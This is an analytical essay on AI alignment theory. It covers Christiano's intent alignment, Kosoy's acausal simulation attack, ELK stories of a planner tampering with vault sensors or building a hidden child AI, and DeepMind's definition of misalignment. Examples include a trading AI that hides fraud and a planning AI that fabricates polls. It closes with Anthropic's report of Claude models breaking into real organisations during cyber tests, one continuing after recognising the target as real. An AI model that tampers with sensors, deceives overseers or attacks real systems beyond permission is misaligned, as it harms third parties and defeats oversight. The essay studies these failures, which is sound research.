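Christiano doesn't claim that good intentions make an AI safe. In the 2018 exchange, Dai asked him about an AI that commits "mindcrime" because it hasn't realised that its user would object. Mindcrime means running computations so detailed that they contain minds capable of suffering. Christiano answered that this AI is trying to do what its user wants and has made a moral error. He calls such errors "mistakes" or "catastrophic mistakes". He treated making an AI competent enough to avoid them as a separate problem, which he had no particular name for but counted as part of AI safety.

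He went further and said that an aligned AI could in principle kill everyone by mistake, and that any sensible definition would have to allow this. An AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is different, because the secrecy shows it knows that people don't want it to succeed.

Dai wasn't satisfied, because an AI can be wrong about what people value in many ways. He thought some errors must be so bad that one would no longer say the AI was trying to do what its user wants, but he couldn't tell where the line was. Christiano had no formal definition. Dai also argued that if an AI understands its user less well than an ordinary person does, it must either refuse most requests that depend on such understanding or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano didn't think this would necessarily make the AI more dangerous overall, since many other things also affect how dangerous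 an assistant is.

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a stronger claim in a later review of Christiano's definition. Shah had expected an AI with good motives and limited ability to make mostly small mistakes. Kosoy replied that an AI can be superhuman at some things and poor at others. If it plans brilliantly but forms beliefs in a flawed way, its well-intentioned mistakes may be sophisticated plans that are catastrophic for the user.

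Her example is an AI called Alpha, which wants to help its user. Alpha considers many hypotheses about where its observations come from, gives each a starting probability (its prior), and updates these as evidence comes in. On one hypothesis it lives on the real Earth. On another, it lives in a simulation that some other agent, Beta, has built to look exactly like the Earth for the time being. The rule for updating is

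new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if simulated ÷ probability of the evidence if real).

As long as the simulation matches the Earth, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. If Alpha's prior makes the simulation three times as likely as the real Earth, Alpha will still think so after a million ordinary observations. Then, at a moment Beta has chosen, the two hypotheses give different predictions about some irreversible action. Alpha means well and takes the action because it would help the user in the simulation, but on the real Earth it is a disaster.

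Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta influences Alpha only through Alpha's reasoning about who might be simulating it. Beta doesn't have to send Alpha a message or exist anywhere near it.

Human approval might not prevent the disaster. Shah argued that if Alpha can predict that its user would say no to the action and takes it anyway, then Alpha isn't willing to accept correction and would be hard to call intent aligned. Kosoy replied that Alpha may not predict a refusal, because the user in the simulated world would say yes. Kosoy added that the real user might also be manipulated into saying yes, because Alpha's belief in the simulation had disrupted the designers' safeguards against manipulation. An honest reporter would repeat Alpha's error, though it might at least reveal that Alpha thinks it is in a simulation, if somebody thought to ask.

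Kosoy believed that a carefully designed prior could prevent the attack. She took this as support for her view, because safety would then depend on the prior as well as on the AI's intentions. She also thought the example showed how hard it is to define intent alignment even informally (as does the case of an AI that wrongly infers its user's wishes). One can say that Alpha made an innocent mistake, or that by the end it was carrying out a hostile agent's plans.

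Shah agreed that a sophisticated, well-meaning AI could in theory cause a catastrophe, and that the simulation case was a real example of bad reasoning leading systematically to disaster, but he didn't see why it was likely. The first very capable AI systems might not think about simulations, or it might be impossible to construct such a convincing hypothesis. Above all, he saw no argument that this was more likely than an AI pursuing something other than what people want. He imagined Kosoy replying that good intentions might cut the total risk from 10% to 3% while her own research programme could cut it to 1%, and he answered that people could work on the remaining risk after solving intent alignment. Kosoy replied that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is large and the solution may take a long time.

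Shah's comparison helps decide what to work on first, but it does not refute the claim that good intentions are not enough, which he accepted. Kosoy's example is also a problem for the argument that better prediction will come anyway. Alpha's false belief predicts every observation exactly as well as the truth does until the irreversible moment, so training on more data of the same kind would not correct it. However, this depends on Alpha starting with a prior that favours the simulation, and the example gives no reason to expect such a prior in the systems people are likely to build.

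Dai raised a plainer case, in which an AI that imitates a well-meaning person consults a superintelligent question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks a question that causes the machine to start working towards harmful ends, which destroys the world. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation presumably didn't want the world destroyed and hadn't predicted that it would be. Dai objected that once the machine goes wrong, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what people want. Shah then agreed that the combined system, if one had to classify it, failed on motivation. Christiano said that the machine is not aligned when someone asks it such questions, and that the combination is not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask them. So even on Christiano's definition, an alignment failure can begin when a person or AI makes a mistake without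 foreseeing its consequences.

### Choosing which consequences to compute

Karnofsky's proposal for an AI that only reports ran into a more practical objection. *Tools versus agents* quotes his later version, in which a "tool AI" calculates which action would best serve some purpose and gives the user a readable summary, including the action's likely intermediate outcomes and some alternatives. An "agent AI" does the same calculation and then carries out the action. A tool asked how to prevent human suffering may suggest killing everyone as well as curing all diseases, but a person can read the list before anything happens.

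Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought "describe the consequences of an action to the user" sounds safe only because it is in English. A designer would have to turn it into something like a rule for making the user's beliefs about the relevant consequences match reality, and much of the difficulty is in specifying which consequences are relevant. Sometimes the full explanation is useless to everyone. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its operator asks why, the true answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves.

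He also pointed out that a planner can't examine every possible plan, so which good plan it proposes depends partly on how it searches, not only on its predictions and goal. This would be true even if it could evaluate exactly how good each plan it examined was. The sun-cream planner is an extreme case.

In a comment that Christiano later quoted, Yudkowsky imagined two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. An AI that doesn't know music is valuable might describe the two plans in the same way. It might also propose to free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music, without listing this as an effect. Its designers could tell it to report all changes to files, but it is unclear whether that should include its own internal files, and a list of every consequence would never end. When people ask what an action will do, they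 are asking about the effects they care about, so somebody has to choose which consequences to describe, and that choice already depends on values.

Christiano argued in 2022 that this objection was out of date, because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, already understood what people care about well enough to pick out the consequences that would matter to them. Nate Soares of MIRI agreed that GPT-3 could handle a problem like the grandmother's music, and said he had thought the example was about how hard it is to specify exactly what one wants. He added that fully automated engineering would require a much deeper understanding of consequences, which GPT-3 lacked. Language models have improved greatly since then, so Christiano's reply is stronger now.

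Knowledge of what people value is most useful for judging consequences that a system has already predicted. A model that knows people value music can flag the lost recordings in a long forecast, but only if the forecast includes them. The same knowledge can also help earlier, when someone decides which forecasts to make. The 1973 system, for example, might have made the missing connection by checking every gas that industry released in large amounts against a list of things people depend on, such as food, water and the ozone layer.

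The 1930 system would have found nothing in the same list linking the refrigerant to ozone loss. But it might have noticed that it could not say where the gas would end up, and the chemists would then have known what to measure.

Yudkowsky wrote that whoever decides to build a planning system in which a person approves each plan should understand exactly what that approval accomplishes. He had tried to work this out himself but had not made much progress on stating it precisely, and he did not say how much protection approval gives people.

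## Is a harm less dangerous when the AI does not know of it?

Defenders of the competence view can argue that an unforeseen harm, however large, is not part of a plan against anybody, because an AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know. If it has never learned how chlorine destroys ozone, it may recommend a gas that thins the ozone layer, but it can't time the damage, hide the evidence or threaten anyone with it.

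An accident doesn't adapt when people try to stop it. CFCs behaved the same way before and after Rowland and Molina published their prediction. A planner that wanted to destroy the ozone layer could have steered people away from measuring the gas, or had another compound ready for when they banned the first.

Rohin Shah made this argument in a discussion of *Is ELK enough?*, Adam Shimi's write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles. Shimi describes two ways the owners of the SmartVault could lose their diamond even if ELK is solved and the reporter is a direct translator.

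### The matrix and the child AI

In one story, the system tampers with all of its sensors so that, for the rest of the plan, they receive exactly the data they would have received if the system had done nothing. Shimi calls this "going into the matrix". Later steps might leave the diamond alone or send it out of the country. Shimi argues that the direct translator could answer "yes" in both cases when the owners ask if the diamond is in the vault, although one would expect it to answer "no" if the diamond were gone.

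This could happen because training scores the predictor only on its forecast of the picture, which no longer depends on the real diamond after the tampering:

P(picture | tampering, diamond in vault) = P(picture | tampering, diamond stolen)

Working out where the diamond has gone therefore cannot improve the forecast. A "lazy" predictor would stop tracking the real diamond and use the same part of its model to track the diamond on the screen, which behaves just as the real one would have if nobody had touched it. The predictor's model then contains only one diamond, and translating that model honestly gives the answer that the diamond is in the vault.

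Shimi says only that such a predictor would be just as accurate as one that tracked both diamonds, and slightly more efficient. He doesn't claim that it is likely. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so if a training strategy fails on a possible predictor, that counts against the strategy even if the predictor is improbable.

The predictor in this story has some of the information that matters. It can safely ignore the real diamond only because it has registered that the sensors will never show the real room again. If the owners ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors, an honest reporter should say yes. The predictor has not inferred where the diamond is, although the plan contains all the information needed to do so. The same kind of inference was missing in the 1973 system.

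The other story removes the clue about tampering as well. The plan builds a second AI, a "child", that is smarter than the predictor. The predictor can't forecast what the child will do, but it can forecast that the camera will go on showing a diamond. Shimi compares the predictor to an ordinary chess player facing Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The player has little idea which moves are coming but can be sure of losing. A predictor that does no more modelling than it needs to might stop modelling the vault once the child exists, and never work out whether the child tampers with the sensors. Shimi is less sure of this step, but finds it plausible. The owners would then have to ask whether the plan builds an AI that *could* tamper with the sensors.

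The owners begin with a simple question about a diamond, and with each story they have to ask a more indirect one. Shimi worries that there are many more such stories and that the owners would need to have thought of all of them. Two examples don't establish this, and he accepts that in each case some question would have revealed the problem. A single broad question, such as whether the camera would still show a diamond if somebody had taken the real one, might not cover every case. The lazy predictor may never have compared those two situations, and an honest reporter can't report a comparison the predictor never made.

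Shah agreed that an AI with a solution to ELK could give false or uninformative answers in both stories. But he said that if it doesn't know where the diamond is, it can't use that knowledge for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it can safely act against people. He asked how the stories were supposed to end in disaster, how the child had been built, and why the first AI hadn't applied safety techniques to it.

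His reply works well for the predictor, but it doesn't explain how the plan came to be chosen. A plan is unlikely to feed every sensor exactly the right false data forever by chance. Something must have selected it, and whatever did so may have information that the predictor lacks. In the second story, the child may know what it is doing to the vault. The first AI's ignorance then makes the owners less safe, since nobody on their side can see what the child is doing.

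An AI can't exploit a fact it doesn't know, but somebody else might know it and exploit it. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar weakness where someone is trying to manipulate people's values. They write that an AI cannot defend anyone if it is completely oblivious to the possibility of an adversary. They think it more likely that the AI would know in the abstract that an adversary might exist and roughly what the adversary would be trying to do, but could not work out any particular move. They hope this would be enough for a defence, which they call plausible but far from certain.

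### What the planner may know

Shimi replied to Shah that he had been treating the planner as separate from the predictor, as he thought the ELK report did. On that view, the planner could prepare a treacherous turn without the predictor knowing, even if the predictor could have found out had it needed to. Shah's argument assumes that "the AI" is one thing that either knows a fact or doesn't. If the planner and predictor are separate, the planner can act on a fact while the reporter accurately reports that the predictor has no record of it.

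Shah said the separate design seemed "so obviously doomed" from a worst-case perspective. The planner "knows" how and why it chose its actions and the predictor doesn't, so the planner could choose a bad sequence that looks good to the predictor. He compared this to plagiarism, which is easy to commit and hard to detect from the finished work alone. A student knows which source they copied, but a teacher with only the essay may have to search a whole library.

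Another commenter imagined a planner that proposes plans and carries out one that the reporter approves, and asked why it would have any reason to choose something secretly bad. Shah replied that something still has to generate the plans. If a capable planner does, it may have information about them that the reporter can't access, and letting the reporter pick among them doesn't change that.

A search can also favour harmful plans when no part of the system knows about the harm. Suppose a planner compares 1,000 gases. The forecasts for 990 of them are complete, and the best of these gases is worth 6. The other ten have forecasts of 10 but are really worth −90, because the forecasts leave out the ozone layer. A random choice would be harmful 1% of the time, but a planner that chooses the best forecast will pick a harmful gas every time. The search favours harmful gases only if the omitted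 harm tends to go with a good forecast, as it did with CFCs, whose inertness made them useful but also let them last long enough to reach the ozone layer.

### Sharing the computation

Shah himself pictured a single neural network with three small sets of outputs, or "heads". The predictor head learns by forecasting data, the planner head learns from people's ratings of its proposals, and the third head is the reporter. The planner chooses the actions in a plan one at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. Most of the computation happens in layers that all three heads share, so Shah hopes nearly all the relevant knowledge will be there too, where the reporter can access it. For extra assurance, he would also feed the planner head's weights, internal activity and outputs into the reporter.

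People rating the planner's proposals would use the reporter to find out what each one was likely to do. Training the planner on those ratings would give it less incentive to look for plans that only seem good.

Shimi conceded that his stories wouldn't really apply to this design. He now saw them as showing how hard ELK becomes for people without access to the planner, and complained that the report never said they need it. His complaint is mostly fair, although a footnote says that ELK would matter for any learned part of the search.

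The repair assumes first that the people responsible for oversight can train or at least inspect the planner. Shimi pointed out that whether they can depends on the design and on when they join the project. If a manufacturer buys a finished planner and adds its own predictor to check the proposals, the system has the separate design again.

It also assumes that the relevant information is in the shared layers. The sun-cream planner shows how this could fail. A preference for long-lived chlorine compounds helps to choose gases but not to forecast how refrigerators will perform, so training could put it in the planner's own head instead. Shah's extra connections would give the reporter access to the preference, but not necessarily to the reason for it. The planner acquired the preference because thinner ozone sold more sun cream in the simulated worlds used in training, and that history may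 not be recorded anywhere in the network. An honest reporter could still describe the preference, and a chemist who heard about it might wonder where it came from.

Access to the predictor's knowledge is also not enough to make the reporter honest. Christiano and colleagues don't want the reporter to learn quickly by sharing parameters with the predictor, because they fear sharing might itself favour a reporter that imitates people. Shah's design needs a solution to ELK and may make one harder to find.

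Knowledge can be hidden even inside a shared network. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that trains a small model in the middle of a forecast, for example to simulate more quickly how certain objects interact. The small model may contain knowledge that the main reporter can't read directly, so the reporter would have to solve a miniature version of ELK. Ordinary training might instead teach the reporter to build an inner reporter that answers as a human would. The researchers suggest identifying the small model and showing it to people during training, so that those people can apply ELK to it themselves, but they describe this and their other ideas as preliminary.

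Shah also guessed at what ARC would want, while warning that his understanding was probably somewhat wrong. He thought that in theory the overseer would need to be able to search through every computation the planner might have carried out. A planner that makes only 20 choices, with ten options each, has 10²⁰ possible computations, far too many to check one by one. He thought that in practice the overseer would use shared weights or a view of the planner's internal activity as hints about which computation the planner had carried out.

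### Thinking that happens outside the model

Such hints concern what happens inside the network. In his 2022 discussion with Christiano, Gabriel Alfour worried mainly about thinking that happens partly outside the network, in notes, calculators, web searches and other tools.

Christiano had a partial answer. In the design they were discussing, which resembles Shah's, the supervisor helps judge any request to use a calculator before anyone sees the result, and a risky request earns a low reward. If the planner does use the calculator, the supervisor sees the result too, so the planner gains no advantage over it.

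Alfour thought that the model could gradually become a small part of a larger system that makes predictions, takes actions and learns from the results. This system would include more and more of the model's surroundings, until the model's own beliefs hardly mattered. A model might start to store information in its environment without people noticing, and perhaps without any part of the model representing this.

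Near the end of the discussion, Christiano agreed with Alfour in principle. He said that a single model with a workspace, even just pencil and paper, can do kinds of thinking that are qualitatively different from anything that happens inside the model. He said such a system could deliberately and creatively disempower everyone "without having any kind of internal representation of that fact". Alfour added that this could also happen by accident, from the model's point of view, and that he expected the workspaces to be much bigger than pencil and paper.

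Suppose, for example, that a model runs the refrigerant business in short sessions and remembers nothing between them except what it writes in a notebook. The notebook lists business tactics, each with a score. In every session, the model picks a high-scoring tactic, changes it slightly, tries it and records the profit. After thousands of sessions, the best tactics might include paying scientists to study anything except the upper atmosphere, only because profits were higher when the company did this. The model does not forecast ozone loss or decide to hide it in any session. If the owners asked an honest reporter why the company funds this research, it could say only that the tactic has scored well.

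This company would also adapt. If a regulator blocked one way of discouraging the research, its profits would fall and the notebook would gradually fill with other ways. Such adaptation was supposed to distinguish a plan from an accident. A person who read the whole notebook might notice the pattern. Christiano had pointed out earlier in the discussion that the long-term notes of AI models at the time were text that people could supervise directly. That protection would weaken if the notes became too long to read, or if the model began using words in ways that people didn't expect.

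Christiano agreed only in part. He was more willing to accept the worry about a network running trillions of times in parallel than the worry about a single large network running one step after another. He also suspected that part of the argument only postponed the explanation. If an AI is hard to align only because it will build a successor that is hard to align, or become part of one, somebody still has to explain why the successor is hard to align. He thought people today should try to put an AI facing this problem in a good position to succeed, much as they should for future humans who will build AI. He considered an AI's entanglement with its tools closer to his own job.

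The two men disagreed most about timing. Christiano compared the problem to somebody worrying, before the invention of writing, that writing would change what humans value. He thought people would have had a long time to deal with this. Alfour replied that machine learning systems can change much faster, but Christiano said the same speed would help the systems find solutions. Alfour agreed that he needed to show that such systems will change quickly in ways they are trying to avoid, without improving as much at preventing those changes. They ran out of time before he could try. Christiano did accept that training on human feedback, testing against adversarial examples and studying a model's internals wouldn't help much with this kind of risk.

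### Patterns that gain influence without a forecast

The same thing could happen inside a network, without a notebook. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that an AI might gain new abilities in ways that ordinary training doesn't control. Christiano replied with a list of ways this could happen, including a form of natural selection. Patterns of thought that tend to acquire power within an AI might come to dominate its behaviour without the AI ever predicting that they would work well. He compared this to ideas that spread among people until they overpower what those people were trying to do. As an extreme case, he suggested that a large enough network might be catastrophically misaligned before any training, because patterns of activity compete inside it during a single run.

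As with the notebook, an honest reporter would have trouble with such a pattern because there is no forecast of its success to report. Christiano hoped that whatever method aligns an AI's deliberate internal searches would also work on this accidental kind. His other hope was to run deliberate searches powerful enough to capture whatever the accidental selection is good at finding, so that people could ask about the result. He thought this would be tough but not obviously impossible. He gave the work a relatively low priority because the problem was very remote from existing systems and didn't seem to him the most likely place for alignment research to get stuck. One critic objected that an approach built on concrete stories of failure will tend to ignore dangers that nobody can yet describe. Christiano thought this critic had misunderstood what he meant by "concrete", which didn't require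 a formal description.

Shah's defence is therefore strongest for the 1930 system. Its builders did not know how chlorine reacts with ozone, and nothing in its training depended on that chemistry, so no part of it could have been aiming at the ozone layer. Selection might still have made the accident more likely by favouring inert gases, but the system would not have resisted efforts to stop the damage once people discovered it. The harm would have been just as large, but people would have had a better chance of stopping it.

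For the 1973 system, the defence holds only until something connects the findings. The reporter might honestly tell the chemists in March that it has no forecast of ozone loss. If the predictor predicts the loss in June, when the gas is already in a million refrigerators, the planner can start to use that prediction. The chemists would therefore have to keep asking after they approved the gas.

The defence does not cover the sun-cream planner, even though the planner contains no forecast of ozone loss. Ozone loss shaped its preferences during training, so it can act in some ways as if it knew of the loss. If the manufacturer forbids one long-lived chlorine compound, the planner will tend to propose another. When the predictor has forecast the loss but the reporter doesn't pass it on, the AI does have the information, so Shah's argument gives no reassurance until somebody solves ELK.

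## Telling foreseen harm from unforeseen harm

Shah's defence works better for some of these systems than for others because they know different things about the ozone layer. An author can decide what an invented system knows, but somebody has to find out what a real AI knows. The competence view depends on finding this out, because it excuses alignment researchers from dealing with harms the system didn't know about, but not with harms it knew about and failed to report.

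### Signs that a model knew better

The closest thing to a test is a list by Christiano and colleagues of seven features that suggest a model knew better. One is that something in the model's computation tracks the fact and improves its forecasts. Suppose the chemists ask whether there will be a tenth less ozone in fifty years, and the reporter says no when the right answer is yes.

For this to be a clear failure, the right and wrong answers must differ by much more than any uncertainty about the amount of ozone. The model must also understand how people use the word "ozone" and answer correctly when people can measure the ozone themselves.

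The tracking must also hold in the case at hand. Suppose today's reading on Dobson's spectrometer is 100 and the predictor forecasts 90 in fifty years. That forecast is exactly right if the ozone thins by a tenth and off by 10 if the ozone stays the same, so the predictor has in effect forecast the ozone loss.

Checking a single forecast isn't enough, because the predictor might have reached 90 by luck. We also can't rely on a good general record, because a predictor that usually predicts ozone levels well might have missed the effect of this particular gas.

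Christiano and colleagues wanted the list only to help them find clear cases in which a training method fails, and a case with all seven features is clear enough for that. They accept that a model might have all seven and still not really know. They also don't know how to test for the features in an arbitrary system, and they expect to rely on human judgement until somebody solves ELK. This doesn't trouble them much, because every method they have considered so far fails in cases where they see little doubt about what the model knew.

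A model may know something without having all these features, so a defender of the competence view needs more than this list to prove that a harm was unforeseen.

### Conclusions that nobody drew

The 1973 system is where a firmer test would be most useful. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 to each of four steps, assuming in each case that the earlier ones have happened: the gas survives in the lower atmosphere, it rises above most of the ozone layer, ultraviolet light breaks it apart, and the chlorine destroys a lot of ozone. The probability of the whole sequence is then

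0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If the system never does this multiplication, no part of it contains the figure 0.66 and none of its forecasts depend on that figure. The four probabilities still commit it to the view that ozone loss is more likely than not, in the sense that denying this would contradict them.

This can't happen in the main example that Christiano and colleagues use to test training methods. They imagine the predictor as a Bayes net, a network in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that lead into it. Before it forecasts the video, it works out the probabilities of all the variables together, so it has already drawn every conclusion that follows from the network. They add in a footnote that an approximate method would be more realistic, because the full calculation can be very hard. A predictor that uses an approximate method may never reach some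 of those conclusions.

They do describe something like an unperformed inference in people. Suppose the SmartVault's camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of if he looked for them. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and decides that nobody has tampered with the camera. The observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it. He had all the ideas he needed to discover the tampering, but it would be odd to say that he knew about it.

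Asking the observer about weakness number 9 would help, because he would then look for it. Similarly, if the chemists ask the 1973 system about ozone, a reporter with some computing power of its own might multiply the four probabilities to answer. The chemists would then be getting knowledge that the system didn't have before they asked. This doesn't affect their decision as long as they ask before they approve the gas, but if they never asked, it makes it harder to say afterwards what the system knew.

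As in the miasma example, a system can also know something and have no duty to report it. Christiano and colleagues imagine that tiny machines in a man's brain influence his choice of a number between 1 and 10. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation for why he said 7, because people don't expect any further explanation. But if the machines make him say that Paris is the capital of France, the explanation that he learned it in school would be plainly wrong. What the AI has to report therefore depends partly on what people already believe about causes. If a harm worked entirely through mechanisms unknown to people, an AI could foresee it and still be allowed to describe the cause as chance.

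### Google DeepMind's broader sense of knowing

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose lead author is also Rohin Shah, draws the line in a different place. It defines misalignment as an AI system *knowingly* causing harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, without knowing that the outputs would have harmful consequences the developer didn't intend. For example, an AI that runs a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance.

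"Knowingly" has a very broad meaning here. Under the paper's fuller definition, an AI is misaligned if it causes harm for "intrinsic reasons" that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the AI could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the AI or in its training process. A factor counts if researchers could detect it with a probe, a small model trained to read the larger model's internal activity, even if the AI couldn't put it into words.

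An extrinsic reason, by contrast, lies in the AI's surroundings. Shah and colleagues call it a mistake when an AI that has not been told the user is at a funeral makes a joke about death that would normally be funny.

One of their examples of misalignment is a system that turns down loan applicants because they belong to a minority group. The system counts as misaligned simply because some part of it changes its evaluation according to the applicant's group. By ARC's criteria, the same system might know which group an applicant belongs to without knowing that it was turning down people who would have repaid their loans.

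Another example is an AI that trades shares. Its training rewards it for making money and penalises it when somebody catches it trading on inside information, so it learns to commit fraud undetected. Training might select for an AI that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraudulent ones. Shah and colleagues still call it misaligned, because the reward produced the behaviour. An honest reporter could reveal little about the fraud if the AI really had forgotten it. But Shah and colleagues also suggest that part of the model may keep track of whether anybody will catch a given action, which a reporter could reveal.

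Applied to the refrigerant, the two approaches agree in the easiest cases and part over the sun-cream planner:

| System | Did it know of the ozone loss? (Christiano and colleagues) | Misalignment or mistake? (Shah and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor forecasts the loss, reporter denies it | Yes | Misalignment |
| Sun-cream planner | No sign that it did | Misalignment |
| 1973 system | No sign that it did | Unclear |
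| 1930 system | No sign that it did | Mistake |

The sun-cream planner never forecast the ozone loss, but its training rewarded choices that led to that loss. This flaw in the training process left the planner with a preference that a probe might detect. The planner is therefore misaligned under DeepMind's definition.

Such a wide definition makes practical sense because Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy that would help, and researchers can look for a learned bias by examining the model and its training, whether or not the model predicted the result. But under this definition, an AI can "knowingly" cause a harm that no part of it foresaw. A defender of the competence view who adopted it could no longer count the sun-cream planner as a failure of competence, nor some cases of sincere moral error that Christiano counts as mistakes by an aligned AI.

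### How much counts as "in principle"?

The words "in principle" make the definition harder to apply to the 1973 system. The system could in principle predict the ozone loss by multiplying four probabilities, which suggests that its harm has an intrinsic reason. But Shah and colleagues also discuss an AI that designs a new compound with unexpectedly destructive properties, like ice-nine, the substance in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes water on contact. They say the reason for this harm is in the environment and that the harm would generally count as a mistake.

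They say the same about mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. They suggest that an AI doing new research might have developed it without understanding the danger if scientists had not already warned of it. Those scientists recognized the danger by reasoning about biology, so an AI with the same knowledge could presumably have recognized it too. The examples suggest that Shah and colleagues mean to count only what the system has worked out or learned, not everything it could work out, though they don't state this in their definition.

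A probe doesn't settle the question, because its result depends on how powerful it is. A very simple probe for a forecast of ozone loss in the 1973 system will find nothing. A more powerful one could learn to read the four probabilities and multiply them, but the probe itself would then have computed the forecast it reported. Christiano and colleagues describe a related danger in interpreting a model's internal workings. When a human concept is a very complicated function of what is inside the model, a reporter can easily "make up" the structure that researchers hope to find.

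Under Shah and colleagues' principle of informed oversight, overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly. Suppose the chemists receive everything in the 1973 system, including the four probabilities. To judge the gas correctly, they have to multiply the probabilities themselves. The principle therefore covers an inference the AI did not make only if people can draw the right conclusions from what the AI gives them, and a powerful system may contain far more than they could ever work through.

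The real history of CFCs might not count as a mistake, because Shah and colleagues require a mistake to come from a short sequence of outputs. They have a separate category, structural risks, for harms that nobody intends and that build up slowly enough that people could in principle respond. An AI's recommendation of the gas would be short, but many companies would then have to make the gas for decades to cause the harm. The paper allows its categories to overlap, so the chemists could treat their approval as the mistake and the decades of production as a structural risk.

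### When the AI is wrong about what people want

So far the missing knowledge has been about chemistry, but an AI can also predict an effect perfectly and be wrong about whether people would mind. Vanessa Kosoy raised this problem in her exchange with Shah about intent alignment. She gave the example of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI infers people's goals from their behaviour. The AI has to assume something about how behaviour relates to goals, and if the assumption is bad, it may infer entirely the wrong goals. Kosoy asked whether such an AI is still trying to do what its user wants, and where the line is between being wrong about the user's wishes and pursuing something completely unrelated to them.

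The earlier numbers for the two refrigerants show how this could happen. The new gas brings benefits worth 10 and does 100 worth of damage to the ozone layer, and the old one is worth 4. Households know nothing about the damage and buy the new gas. An AI watches them and assumes that buyers understand the consequences of what they buy. Let w be the weight that they give to the damage, where 1 means that they count it in full. They would prefer the new gas only if

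10 − 100w > 4, or w < 0.06.

The AI concludes that people count less than 6% of the damage. It forecasts the ozone loss correctly and recommends the gas anyway, expecting no objection.

One can say that this AI is aligned by Christiano's definition and has made a catastrophic mistake, since it is trying to do whatever people want. It looks misaligned by DeepMind's definition, because the designers built the bad assumption into its training. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm and not only on the algorithm itself. Christiano had conceded something similar about very weak systems, writing that if an assistant can't recognise its user or communicate with him, it may not mean much to ask whether the assistant is aligned with him.

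How the AI responds to objections can help show the difference. If it learns that the households are horrified and changes its recommendation, we can reasonably call it a helper that was wrong. But the same bad assumption may affect how it treats the objection. An AI that trusts purchases more than words might discount the households' complaints about the gas because they kept buying refrigerators. Its designers could still say it was trying to help, but people who dealt with it would notice little difference from an AI with some other goal.

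Shah and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a city-planning AI knows that most people wouldn't like its plan but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints. The researchers count it as misaligned. It may sincerely believe that people would ultimately want the plan, but it knows that the polls are false.

In both examples, an honest reporter would tell the chemists about the ozone loss and the city's officials about the polls, even if nobody could settle what the AI was trying to do. Kosoy's objection is therefore stronger against a definition based on what an AI is trying to do than against one based on its knowledge of definite facts. It also shows that people who want to know whether an AI foresaw a harm need to ask both what it expected to happen and whether it expected anyone to mind.

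### Three Claude models and three beliefs

Investigators can now ask both questions about real systems, because many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work. This reasoning gives at least some evidence of what an agent believed when it did something harmful.

The AI company Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which one of its Claude models had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models' task was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using.

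The easiest case to classify involved an internal research model that believed the real machines it reached were part of the exercise and broke into one company's application. It stopped after noticing that the machine had no connection with the exercise and concluding that the target was real. Until then, its false belief came mainly from what people had told it, as in the example of the joke at the funeral. The break-in was therefore a mistake by DeepMind's definition, although Anthropic would have liked the model to stop sooner.

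Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that the model had never heard of, and the model then gained access to more of that company's systems. Early in the run, it had reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. It did not reconsider, even when real systems began to install the software.

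Mythos 5 had therefore predicted that its actions would cause harm if the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it wasn't. ARC's criteria don't help much here. The same actions would have worked equally well in a perfect simulation, so their success is no evidence that something inside the model was tracking whether the registry was real. By DeepMind's definition, the false statement in the prompt is an extrinsic reason for the harm, but the poor reasoning about the date happened inside the model. The incident has features of both a mistake and misalignment.

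An honest but false belief that it was in a simulation would not make the model's action reasonable either. Suppose that finding the hidden information is worth 1 and a real attack does 100 worth of damage. Even if the model is 95% sure that it is in a simulation, the expected damage from going ahead is 5, for a gain of 1. Anthropic reports the model's conclusion but not how confident the model was. The company does say that the lengths the model went to were less than ideal, whatever it believed, and that the company will do more training on this.

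Claude Opus 4.7 is the hardest of the three to excuse. In four runs it broke into a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and in at least some of them it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, it was wrong about having permission, but it still knew that it was attacking a real company.

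Anthropic says models that recognised a system as real and kept going did so because they assumed this was part of the challenge. That may be true, but the details it gives clearly support this explanation in only two of the four runs, and it doesn't describe comparable reasoning for the other two.

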